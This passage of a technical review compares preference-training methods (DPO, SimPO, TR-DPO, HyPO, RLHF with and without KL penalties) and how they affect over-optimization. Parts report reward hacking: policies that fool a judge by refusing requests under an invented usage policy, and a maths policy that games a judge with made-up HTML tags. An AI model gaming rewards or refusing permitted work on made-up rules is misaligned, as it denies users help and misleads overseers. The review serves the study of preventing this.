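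Without length normalization, IRPO scored above DPO in three of the four settings and below it on Mistral base. With length normalization, IRPO differs from SimPO mainly in using a learned offset for each pair instead of a constant, and it beat SimPO in only one setting. The learned offsets were therefore usually no better than a well-tuned constant. The discriminator's offsets might be poor, though, so a reference model's offsets could still do better.

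Length explains most of SimPO's win, so the win does not show that the reference is unnecessary. But well-tuned losses without a reference roughly match well-tuned DPO on chat benchmarks, so the per-pair offset that the reference margin provides appears to be replaceable there. Nearly all of these results come from models of 3 to 14 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024, with language models as judges. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B on maths problems without such a judge, and also found no consistent difference between using a reference log-ratio and using ORPO's odds.

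### Maths and knowledge after training

A reference might still protect abilities that chat benchmarks don't measure. Meng and colleagues tested their models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Knowledge barely changed. SimPO's largest fall on MMLU was 1.4 points and DPO's was 1.6. The GSM8K scores moved much more:

| Model | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
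|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

DPO kept more maths ability than SimPO in two settings, by 5 and 7 points, and the two were about equal in the other two settings. On Llama 3 instruct, both lost more than a quarter of their maths score. IPO, which holds the policy to a finite distance from the reference on each pair, had the largest drop of these methods on Llama 3 base, from 46.3 to 22.7. The reference may have helped a little, but it didn't prevent forgetting.

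CPO and ORPO lost at most about four points and sometimes gained. Meng and colleagues attribute ORPO's scores to its supervised term, and they cite other researchers who reduced the drop in scores by adding a supervised term to a preference loss. Similarly, Ouyang and colleagues found that mixing pretraining text into RLHF restored performance that a stronger KL penalty could not.

The likelihood term may not fully explain why CPO and ORPO forgot less. RRHF also has one, yet its GSM8K score on Mistral base fell from 28.1 to 4.8. CPO and ORPO also improved chat quality least, so they may have forgotten less partly because they changed the model less. On Llama 3 instruct, ORPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 2.5 points, while DPO raised it by 14.3. Meng and colleagues add that some of the falls in maths scores might come from a mismatch between the chat format used in training and the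 maths test's format.

### What keeps the policy close

SimPO's loss has no penalty for moving away from the SFT checkpoint, but Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence from it stayed fairly small. They attribute this to a small learning rate, preference data that covers many kinds of task, and the tendency of language models to learn new things without losing old ones. They also warn that a model could, in principle, reach a low SimPO loss while producing degenerate text.

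The size of the run also limits how far the model moves from its starting point. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 training pairs, so one epoch in batches of 128 takes about 480 steps. These experiments used the Adam optimizer, which moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step. With a peak learning rate of 0.000001 and a schedule that falls towards zero, a parameter can move only about 0.00024 over the run. This limits the change in weights more directly than it limits the KL, because tiny changes to billions of parameters can still alter behaviour a great deal, as the GSM8K scores show.

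β is a less reliable control without a reference. In DPO, a large β nearly stops training on every pair after a very small shift. Without a reference, a pair that starts in the wrong order keeps a high weight until the policy has reordered it. Gorbatovski and colleagues observed the consequence: the KL did not approach zero at high β for the methods based on odds. In Meng and colleagues' runs, a larger β reduced the KL for both SimPO and DPO, but more sharply for DPO.

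Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the starting model and the amount of SFT data. ORPO scored 14.8 in its original one-stage form, applied directly to a pretrained model, and 24.1 when its preference loss was applied after a separate SFT stage. With 10% of the usual 208,000 SFT examples, every method reached at least 95% of the score it got with all of them. With 1 to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than SimPO and ORPO. A reference may therefore help when the starting model has had little fine-tuning, but all these runs reused settings chosen for a fully fine-tuned model.

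Meng and colleagues tried one to three epochs and found that one was generally best for every method, including DPO, so reference-free methods are not the only ones that need a short run. Many of the DPO runs on Reddit summaries also peaked early.

The evidence is mixed on whether preference training without a reference needs a lower learning rate. On Gorbatovski and colleagues' two tasks with Llama 3.2 3B, the best rates were 7×10⁻⁷ and 1×10⁻⁶ for DPO, 3×10⁻⁷ and 7×10⁻⁷ for SimPO, and 3×10⁻⁷ and 5×10⁻⁷ for ORPO. Lower rates would make sense for SimPO and ORPO if smaller steps helped keep the model close to its starting point, as the reference does in DPO. But on Mistral 7B all three methods did best at 3×10⁻⁷, and Meng and colleagues' best SimPO run on Llama 3 instruct used 1×10⁻⁶, the highest rate they tried.

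Çağatan and Akgün varied the learning rate in a harder setting, where the policy generates its own responses and a learned reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries, replacing the KL penalty with a length-normalized entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 1e-6, the 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B models all over-optimized, although training with the KL penalty worked at that rate. At 1e-7, the 1B and 6.9B models trained stably. The 1B model improved about as much without the entropy bonus, so the low learning rate was enough by itself. The 2.8B model over-optimized even at 5e-8. They ran each configuration only once, so the 2.8B result may be due to chance.

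Çağatan and Akgün suspect that SimPO avoids these failures because its dataset is fixed. In reinforcement learning, when a policy generates a response that the reward model scores too highly, training makes that response more likely. A policy trained on fixed pairs can't find and reinforce such responses.

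## Substitution experiments: stronger, moving and partly ignored references

Deleting the reference model removes all its properties at once. Several research groups instead kept a reference in the objective and changed which model it was, how long it stayed fixed, or which pairs it applied to. Their results help separate the value of having a reference from the value of using the SFT checkpoint as that reference.

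### A stronger model as the reference

Liu and colleagues trained the same two 7B models as in their β sweep, but with more capable models as the reference. One was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which itself scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and the other was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40. They tried five values of β for each combination, with these best scores:

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
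|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Mistral gained four points from the stronger Mistral reference. With the same reference, Tulu 2 ended below its starting score, and its output degenerated whenever β was 0.1 or less.

In the two combinations that beat the usual reference, the best β was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when each model was its own reference. This may be because the DPO gradient weights pairs unequally from the first step when the reference differs from the policy. At β = 1, a pair has a weight of 0.99995 if its reference margin is 10 above the policy margin, and 0.00005 if it is 10 below. Training then focuses almost entirely on pairs that the stronger model separates more clearly than the policy does, and nearly stops on each pair when the policy catches up.

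This is close to copying the stronger model's margins. At β = 10, Mistral's score still rose from 7.57 to 18.74, although with Mistral itself as the reference, a shift of one nat would have cut a pair's weight to 0.00005. Mistral's best score was also almost the same as its reference's. The gain may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge, and a developer who has that model could use it instead.

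Liu and colleagues suggest, as "one possible explanation", that a reference must be compatible with the model in training. They note that Mistral and its successful reference share a base model, while Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2, the predecessor of Llama 3. But they tested only these four combinations and did not measure how similar the models were. They mention KL as a possible measure, but warn that it is hard to estimate. Tulu 2's gain from the Llama reference was only 0.7 points, less than the standard error of either score. Mistral's gain and Tulu 2's loss with the Mistral reference are each about twice the standard error of the difference. The two references also differ in size and training data, so the explanation based on related base models is still a guess, though it fits all four results.

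A compatible reference model does not seem to need the same vocabulary as the policy. Llama 3 and Tulu 2 split text into tokens differently, but the DPO loss only uses each model's total log-probability for a response.

### A reference trained on the same pairs

Pan and colleagues get a better reference without an outside model. Their method, Pre-DPO, first trains the SFT checkpoint with DPO or SimPO. It then goes back to the SFT checkpoint and trains it with DPO on the same pairs, using the model from the first run as the reference.

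At the start of the second run, a pair's weight is

σ( β × [margin after the first run − margin of the SFT checkpoint] )

Suppose β is 0.1, and the first run raised one pair's margin by 20 and lowered another's by 10. The second run starts with weights of 0.88 and 0.27 on these pairs, where ordinary DPO would give both 0.5. This favors pairs that the model learned easily over pairs that conflicted with the rest of the data. Pan and colleagues argue that this makes better use of the data, because some of the conflicting pairs are too hard for the model to learn.

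In tests on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the second run added an average of 2.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 points on Arena-Hard. The second run starts again from the SFT checkpoint, so the gain isn't simply due to continuing the first run. However, the method needs two full training runs.

A weaker anchor is another possible explanation. If both runs use DPO at the same β and reach their optimum, they produce the same final policy as a single run at β/2. But Pan and colleagues searched for the best β for each method, so a lower effective β probably isn't the whole explanation. Real runs also stop far from the optimum, so the order in which the model learns pairs can matter.

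Pre-DPO also improved on SimPO when SimPO supplied the first model. A policy trained without a reference can therefore be a useful reference itself.

### Ignoring the reference on some pairs

The HyPO of Yuan and colleagues keeps the reference margin when it is positive and replaces it with zero when it is negative:

−log σ( β × [ policy margin − max(0, reference margin) ] )

HyPO addresses premature satisfaction, its paper's term for the early loss of weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. At β = 0.1 and with the SFT checkpoint as the reference, a pair whose margin starts at −50 has an initial weight of 0.993, the same as without a reference. A pair that starts at +50 has a weight of 0.5, as in DPO, whereas without a reference it would have only 0.007. HyPO therefore gives wrongly ranked pairs more weight than DPO does and still trains on the others.

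Yuan and colleagues compared the DPO and HyPO losses on Llama 3 8B, using the same SFT checkpoint and settings. The judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time. The policy ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly with HyPO, compared with 55.9% with DPO. Training took about the same time with both.

Their main results show larger gains, between 3.8 and 10.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 across four settings. But that version of HyPO also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and requires the policy margin to clear an additional constant of 10. An ablation on Llama 3 8B separates these changes. The scores below average four results, from the base and instruct models on AlpacaEval 2 with and without length control:

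| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full HyPO | 41.0 |
| Without the constant | 39.5 |
| Without the SimPO-trained reference | 36.9 |
| Without either | 36.8 |
| DPO | 32.1 |

Replacing negative margins with zero accounts for 4.7 of the 8.9 points between DPO and the full method. This change alone brought DPO level with SimPO, a good reference-free method that averages 36.5 on the same four results. Most of HyPO's lead over SimPO came from using a SimPO-trained model as the reference. The two changes complement each other because even the SimPO-trained reference ranks about 45% of the pairs wrongly.

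Longer answers may explain part of the gain. On Mistral instruct, the full HyPO raised the score without length control from 31.4 to 47.9, but the length-controlled score only from 35.1 to 38.9. HyPO does not divide log-probabilities by length, and in many of the pairs with negative margins, the preferred response is longer. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that HyPO could amplify labelling mistakes, since a negative margin sometimes means the reference is right and the label is wrong.

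Pre-DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the first run learned easily, while HyPO gives the most weight to pairs that the starting model gets most wrong. Both methods improve on DPO, so neither result establishes which pairs should get the most weight. The results do show that the SFT checkpoint's margins are not the best offsets available.

### A reference that follows the policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, let the reference change during training. Their method, Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), has two versions. The soft update moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the policy's after every training step:

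new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference

The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps and leaves it fixed in between. Neither version changes the loss itself, and the same updates work with IPO.

A hard update restores the weight of pairs that the policy has already learned. If training has raised a pair's margin by 60 at β = 0.05, its weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05. The update makes the reference equal to the policy again, which returns the weight to 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues think this prevents a common failure of DPO, in which the probabilities of both responses fall. As the weights shrink, the loss becomes nearly flat, so the policy has little chance to reverse the fall. On a small problem from Rafailov and colleagues, which involves choosing paths through a tree, both versions of TR-DPO put less probability than DPO on paths absent from the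 data.

On Llama 3 8B base, hard updates raised DPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 18.2 to 27.7 and IPO's from 14.4 to 28.1. IPO's large gain makes sense because its loss targets a fixed distance from the reference, so the target moves when the reference does. On the instruct model, the gains were 2.5 points for DPO and 7.0 for IPO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scores for ordinary DPO and IPO from the SimPO paper instead of running those methods themselves. Yuan and colleagues later ran both DPO and TR-DPO, and their length-controlled scores were:

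| Setting | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | 22.6 | 24.9 | 27.3 |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 24.3 | 31.8 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 46.0 |

TR-DPO's advantage over DPO is therefore repeatable on these benchmarks, although it is small on Mistral. On Llama 3, TR-DPO roughly matches SimPO without dividing by length.

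The results on smaller tasks are less consistent. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared TR-DPO with DPO on dialogue and Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in five of six comparisons with hard updates every 512 steps, but in only three of six with soft updates at α = 0.6. Each comparison used 500 prompts, so the gap between win and loss rates has a standard error of about four percentage points, and many of the gaps were no larger than that.

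TR-DPO's results depend heavily on how often the reference changes. On Reddit summaries with the 2.8B model, TR-DPO won 47% of comparisons and lost 42% when the reference changed every 512 steps. When the reference changed every 64 steps, it won 30% and lost 60%. Pan and colleagues note that frequent updates make the pairs' weights more equal. This would push the loss towards the constant weighting that caused a model to degenerate in the original DPO experiments.

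The soft updates fit this explanation less well. If the policy moves steadily, the reference trails it by about (1 − α)/α steps, which is two-thirds of a step at α = 0.6 and a quarter at α = 0.8, so the weights should be close to 0.5 in both cases. Yet on Reddit summaries α = 0.6 was slightly better than DPO, while α = 0.8 lost 75% of its comparisons. On Llama 3, however, α = 0.8 and hard updates every 32 steps both worked well, so a developer has to tune the update rate for each model and dataset.

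Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested whether a moving reference does more than let the policy move further from its starting point. They trained the 2.8B model on dialogue at several values of β and measured each policy's KL from the original SFT checkpoint. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts on qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. Near the SFT checkpoint, DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same. Further away, DPO's answers got worse sooner, while TR-DPO reached a higher peak and scored higher at the same KL. IPO showed the same pattern.

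The curves don't coincide, so distance from the SFT checkpoint doesn't fully determine quality. Using a low β in ordinary DPO is therefore not a full substitute for moving the reference.

### Resets in reinforcement learning

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL, which also resets the reference, in this case during prolonged reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable rewards. Such training tends to stall after a few hundred steps because the KL from the fixed reference grows until the penalty dominates the objective. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. It also clears the optimizer state, the running averages of past gradients used to set each step.

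ProRL uses the penalty of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. For each token, the penalty adds

β × ( reference probability / policy probability − 1 )

to the learning signal. If a token has become four times as probable as it was under the reference, this term is −0.75β, and if it has become ten times less probable, the term is +9β. When every sampled answer to a prompt is correct, the comparison of rewards contributes nothing and only this pull towards the reference remains. At a reset the two probabilities are equal, so the pull disappears until the policy moves again.

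*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a similar remedy for long runs. Extending one run with unchanged settings led to a sharp drop on Codeforces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. In other cases, progress stalled and the KL suddenly spiked. The researchers reset the reference and the optimizer state together to restore stability, so the recovery doesn't show that the old reference was the cause.

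If the penalty had merely become too strong, a smaller β would do as well as a reset. The algebra makes this prediction exact. The first stage of training has the optimum

π₁ ∝ π_ref × exp( r / β )

With π₁ as the new reference, the second stage has the optimum

π₂ ∝ π₁ × exp( r / β ) ∝ π_ref × exp( 2r / β )

After i stages the exponent is i × r / β, so the optimum is the same as with a fixed reference at β/i. In the earlier three-response example, one stage at β = 1 gives (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) and a second gives (0.07, 0.27, 0.66), the same as a single stage at β = 0.5.

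Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this prediction on Reddit summaries. A large reward model supplied the gold reward, and they trained a smaller reward model on its preferences to serve as the proxy. They then trained policies with GRPO, resetting the reference every 200 steps or keeping it fixed. The gold reward model preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's own summary at these rates:

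| Model | SFT checkpoint | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference added 8 to 16 points for three of the models but nothing for Qwen 1.5B, which already did well with a fixed reference. TR-DPO performed about as well as DPO, and Ackermann and colleagues speculate that updates help DPO less because it has no separate reward model to exploit.

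For Pythia 1B, a run with resets at β = 0.3 should have about the same optimum after five stages as a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. Their proxy rewards were similar after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. None of the constant values of β tested with a fixed reference matched the resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i at stage i worked better than a constant β, but not as well as resets.

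The optimum therefore can't explain the difference, and Ackermann and colleagues conclude that it comes from the training dynamics. They observed that within each stage the gradient first grew and then shrank. As it shrank, the proxy reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. They link this to gradient regularization, a bias towards solutions where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward. They explain the comparison with a falling β differently, saying that the new reference holds the policy near the good region found in the previous stage. In that account, a reference is still useful, but the SFT checkpoint is no longer the right one.

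The results for different stage lengths support both explanations. In a run of fixed total length, leaving more steps between resets generally gave a better gold reward at a given KL from the SFT checkpoint. TR-DPO had also done worse on Reddit summaries when the reference was updated very often. A reference seems to need to stay fixed for a while to be useful, even if it shouldn't stay fixed for the whole run.

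Resets helped less on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the answers. Compared with a fixed reference, resets raised the win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% for Qwen 0.5B but lowered it from 52.8% to 49.2% for Qwen 3B. The researchers repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5B model, and resets beat the fixed reference only once. The gains on summaries are large enough to take seriously, but they come from small models and one task.

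Resetting the reference also protects the SFT model's earlier abilities less in a long run than keeping it frozen would. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the penalty at β = 0.3 keeps the optimal policy within 6.7 nats of its current reference, but after five stages the limit on its distance from the SFT checkpoint is 33 nats. A moving reference mainly limits how far the policy can move within one stage, and smaller training steps might do that as well.

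## RLHF experiments: a learned reward with and without the KL penalty

The reset experiments compared ways of applying a KL penalty, but they did not measure how much the penalty itself contributes when a policy trains against a learned reward. Measuring that requires comparing runs with and without the penalty, using a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's errors.

### The gold-reward design

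Human judgements would be the obvious measure, but comparing many checkpoints from many runs requires a great many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of people. The design has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a strong reward model, the gold reward model, and treat its scores as the truth.
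2. The starting policy generates pairs of responses, and the gold model labels the better one in each pair.
3. A weaker reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels without seeing the gold scores.
4. The policy trains against the proxy, and the researchers score its responses with both models along the way.

If the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, the policy is exploiting the proxy's errors.

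Gao and colleagues used a gold model with six billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they held back a tenth of these for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

This design measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, so it can't detect cases where the gold model's scores don't match what people want.

### Over-optimized summaries

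Stiennon and colleagues had already shown over-optimization with real labelers in 2020. They trained several summarization policies with PPO, each with a different β, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that had moved slightly away from the SFT checkpoint did better than the checkpoint itself. With further optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with their preferences.

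The reward model favored longer summaries, an error that a policy could exploit. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

All of these policies were trained with a KL penalty, so the penalty did not prevent over-optimization when β was too small. But β and the distance from the reference changed together in this experiment, so we cannot tell whether the penalty did anything besides limit that distance.

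### Gold reward against distance

The formula that Rafailov and colleagues applied to DPO comes from Gao and colleagues, who fitted it to reinforcement learning. It gives the gain in gold reward over the starting policy as d × (a − b log d), where d is again the square root of the KL. The gain rises to a peak and then falls, returning to zero when d is e times its value at the peak and the KL is about 7.4 times its value there.

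Larger proxies had about the same *a* but a smaller *b*, so the peak was higher and came later. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

The experiments also included best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to raise the proxy reward by the same amount. The KL at which quality peaks therefore depends on the method, so a limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another.

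### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. In one set, they varied the penalty's coefficient β, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. With a larger β, training settled at a smaller KL. But at any given KL, the gold reward was about the same with and without the penalty, so they compare the penalty's effect to early stopping.

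The penalty raised the *proxy* reward at a given KL. This agrees with the theory, because the optimum of the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at that KL. The objective does not ensure that a higher proxy reward reflects better answers, and in this experiment the answers were no better.

If the result holds generally, a developer could drop the penalty and instead stop training at the right moment. Choosing when to stop requires some measure of true quality, as does choosing β. A developer who wants to stop at a particular KL must also keep the starting checkpoint to measure it, but only for occasional checks, not for computing gradients.

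The researchers were cautious about this result because they mostly used default PPO settings and had seen some evidence that it in particular could be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also pointed out that PPO limits each update, which slows the growth of the KL from the starting policy even in runs without a KL penalty. They didn't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty.

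The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL but requires more training steps. Gao and colleagues found otherwise in their experiment, but it covered only one setup, with models from 2022.

### How much distance the data can support

More preference data should allow the policy to move further before quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much further. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL, no method can improve the average gold reward by more than

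σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards, and p is the probability that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01, the bound stops rising at a KL of about 7.6 nats for 100,000 comparisons and about 9.9 nats for a million.

The proof assumes that responses have independent rewards, so comparing responses gives no information about any others. Real reward models generalize between responses, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the general shape held in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in gold reward.

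Those experiments used best-of-n and direct reweighting of the reference's responses, not reinforcement learning. The result supports limiting the policy's distance from the reference according to the amount of data, but a stopping rule might enforce that limit just as well as a penalty.

### When the policy fools the gold judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found that adding a KL penalty did not improve performance, so they left it out. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the scores of a gold judge, the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. They then used the Qwen3 models as the reward for training three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

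When the judge gave a score immediately, the proxy reward rose while the gold score eventually fell, as in the earlier experiments. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring achieved high gold scores. A Llama policy did well with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge but over-optimized severely with a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason.

However, the successful policies had learned to cheat by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. This also fooled the gold judge, and it fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-V2.

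A rising gold score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems when the gold model is a language model. A KL penalty might not have prevented this either. The invented policies are fluent text, and if the starting model already uses a strategy occasionally, using it more often adds little KL divergence, as in the earlier example of a model that cheats on coding tasks.

### AlpacaFarm: a case where the penalty helped

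Ackermann and colleagues found a clear benefit. They used the same AlpacaFarm setup as in their reset experiments, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. The reward models started from the same SFT checkpoints as the Qwen 2.5 policies. These are the win rates against the dataset's reference answers:

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
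| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Without regularization, the two smaller models hardly improved on their SFT checkpoints. The KL penalty added between 4 and 9 points. The researchers used early stopping based on win rates for every method, so the penalty seems to have helped here in ways that early stopping alone did not.

The disagreement with Gao and colleagues may be partly due to the training algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues updated the policy only once on each batch of responses. PPO-style clipping has no effect on such an update, because the policy is still the version that generated the batch. Their unregularized runs therefore lacked the limit that clipping placed on policy changes in Gao and colleagues' runs. But the algorithm can't be the full explanation, since Ouyang and colleagues used PPO for InstructGPT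 and still got poor human ratings with β at zero.

The learning rate may matter as well. The lowest of the three rates Ackermann and colleagues tried was 1×10⁻⁶. At that rate, Çağatan and Akgün's Pythia models over-optimized without a KL penalty, but two of the three model sizes trained stably at 1×10⁻⁷. The AlpacaFarm results show that the penalty helped at ordinary learning rates, but they don't rule out that a run without it could have done as well at a lower rate.

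### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty at all three sizes, and it doesn't use a reference model. It changes the objective to

expected reward − γ × ‖gradient of the expected reward‖²

The gradient is taken with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is large where a small change in the parameters would change the reward a lot, so the method steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward.

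Suppose a policy has one parameter and can climb either of two equally high reward peaks. At distance x from the top, the reward is lower by 50x² on the sharp peak and by 0.5x² on the flat one. At x = 0.1, the slopes are 10 and 0.1, so the penalties, which are γ times the squared slope, are 100γ and 0.01γ. Both penalties are zero at the top, but noisy training steps rarely leave a policy exactly there, so the penalty favors the flat peak.

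The implementation estimates the penalty's gradient from two ordinary gradients. It computes one, temporarily moves the parameters a small distance ε along it, and computes another on the same responses. The difference between the two, divided by ε, measures how quickly the gradient changes. In the maths experiments, this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

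Ackermann and colleagues argue that the proxy reward is more accurate at flat peaks. They reason that if the reward changes little when the policy's parameters change slightly, it should also change little between similar responses. True quality changes gradually between similar responses, so a large jump in the proxy reward between two of them must be an error. A policy on a flat peak rarely produces such pairs.

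Their proof assumes that responses vary continuously and are normally distributed around an average response, which isn't true of text. It also needs a way to measure how similar two responses are. The assumption of gradual change is especially doubtful in maths, where one wrong digit can make an answer worthless. The researchers acknowledge these problems and offer their experiments as the evidence for language models.

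They also acknowledge that the method could favor a flat peak where the proxy reward is wrong. A reward model that steadily overrates longer answers might create such a peak, because its error grows gradually with length. A KL penalty would at least discourage a large shift towards long answers if the reference model rarely produces them.

Gradient regularization's measured advantage over the KL penalty is fairly small except at 3B. It scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher in all three repetitions of the 1.5B experiment, but the KL runs themselves ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%. At 3B it led by 6.4 points, but this lead is less certain because only two values of β and one of γ were tried.

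Gradient regularization did not always outperform the KL penalty. In a small ablation on Reddit summaries, with one run per setting, it reached at most 58.4% with Pythia 1B. In the main comparison, the same model reached 62.2% with a fixed KL penalty and 78.1% with reference resets. The experiments may differ in other ways, but these results make it harder to claim that gradient regularization can replace the penalty in every setting.

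### A rule against a judge

The value of the penalty should depend on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, by changing how they rewarded correct answers. In one version a rule checked the final answer. In the other, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct read the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, then scored correctness from 1 to 5. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. True accuracy after training was:

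| Reward | Policy | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the rule gave the reward, the 0.5B policy scored eight points lower with the KL penalty than without it, and the penalty made almost no difference to the 1.5B policy. When the judge gave the reward, the 1.5B policy trained without the penalty lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, while the one trained with it improved by 18 points. The researchers examined a policy that had learned to fool the judge and found unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags in its answers.

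This is the clearest evidence that the penalty matters more when the policy can exploit the reward. But the most striking figure, 1.9%, comes from a single run. The researchers trained the 0.5B policies three times each, and the penalty's advantage with the judge was only 3.5 points, about the size of the variation between runs. They used β = 0.05 throughout without tuning it. A smaller β might have hurt performance less with the rule, and a larger one might have protected the small policy better from the judge's errors.

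Stopping early could also have prevented some of the damage. In the unregularized 0.5B run with the judge, true accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. A developer with a few hundred checked answers could have noticed the drop, although this check is harder to arrange for tasks without a correct answer.

Using a better judge also helped. An unregularized 0.5B policy trained with a 4B judge reached about the same accuracy as one trained with gradient regularization and the 1.5B judge. The runs took 88 and 84 minutes, respectively.

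Policies could mildly exploit even the rule-based reward. Its formatting terms added up to 3 points, compared with 2 for a correct answer, and the unregularized 0.5B policy focused too much on format. With gradient regularization, the policy earned slightly less formatting reward but solved more problems. The KL penalty lowered accuracy further, so staying closer to the reference did not correct for this flaw in the reward.

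A KL penalty can therefore be worth using when the reward is exploitable, but it isn't always necessary even then, because changing the optimizer or the judge protected the policy at least as well in these experiments.

### Repairing the reward instead

Some methods address errors in the reward directly. One trains several reward models and gives lower scores to responses on which they disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two ways to combine the models' scores. Suppose three models give a response 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, 0.1. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average, 0.6, and subtracts a multiple of the variance, where the variance is 0.13.

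The worst-case method works as long as at least one reward model in the ensemble doesn't overrate the response. If all of them learned from the same data to overrate long answers, the ensemble won't detect the error. Earlier work cited in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

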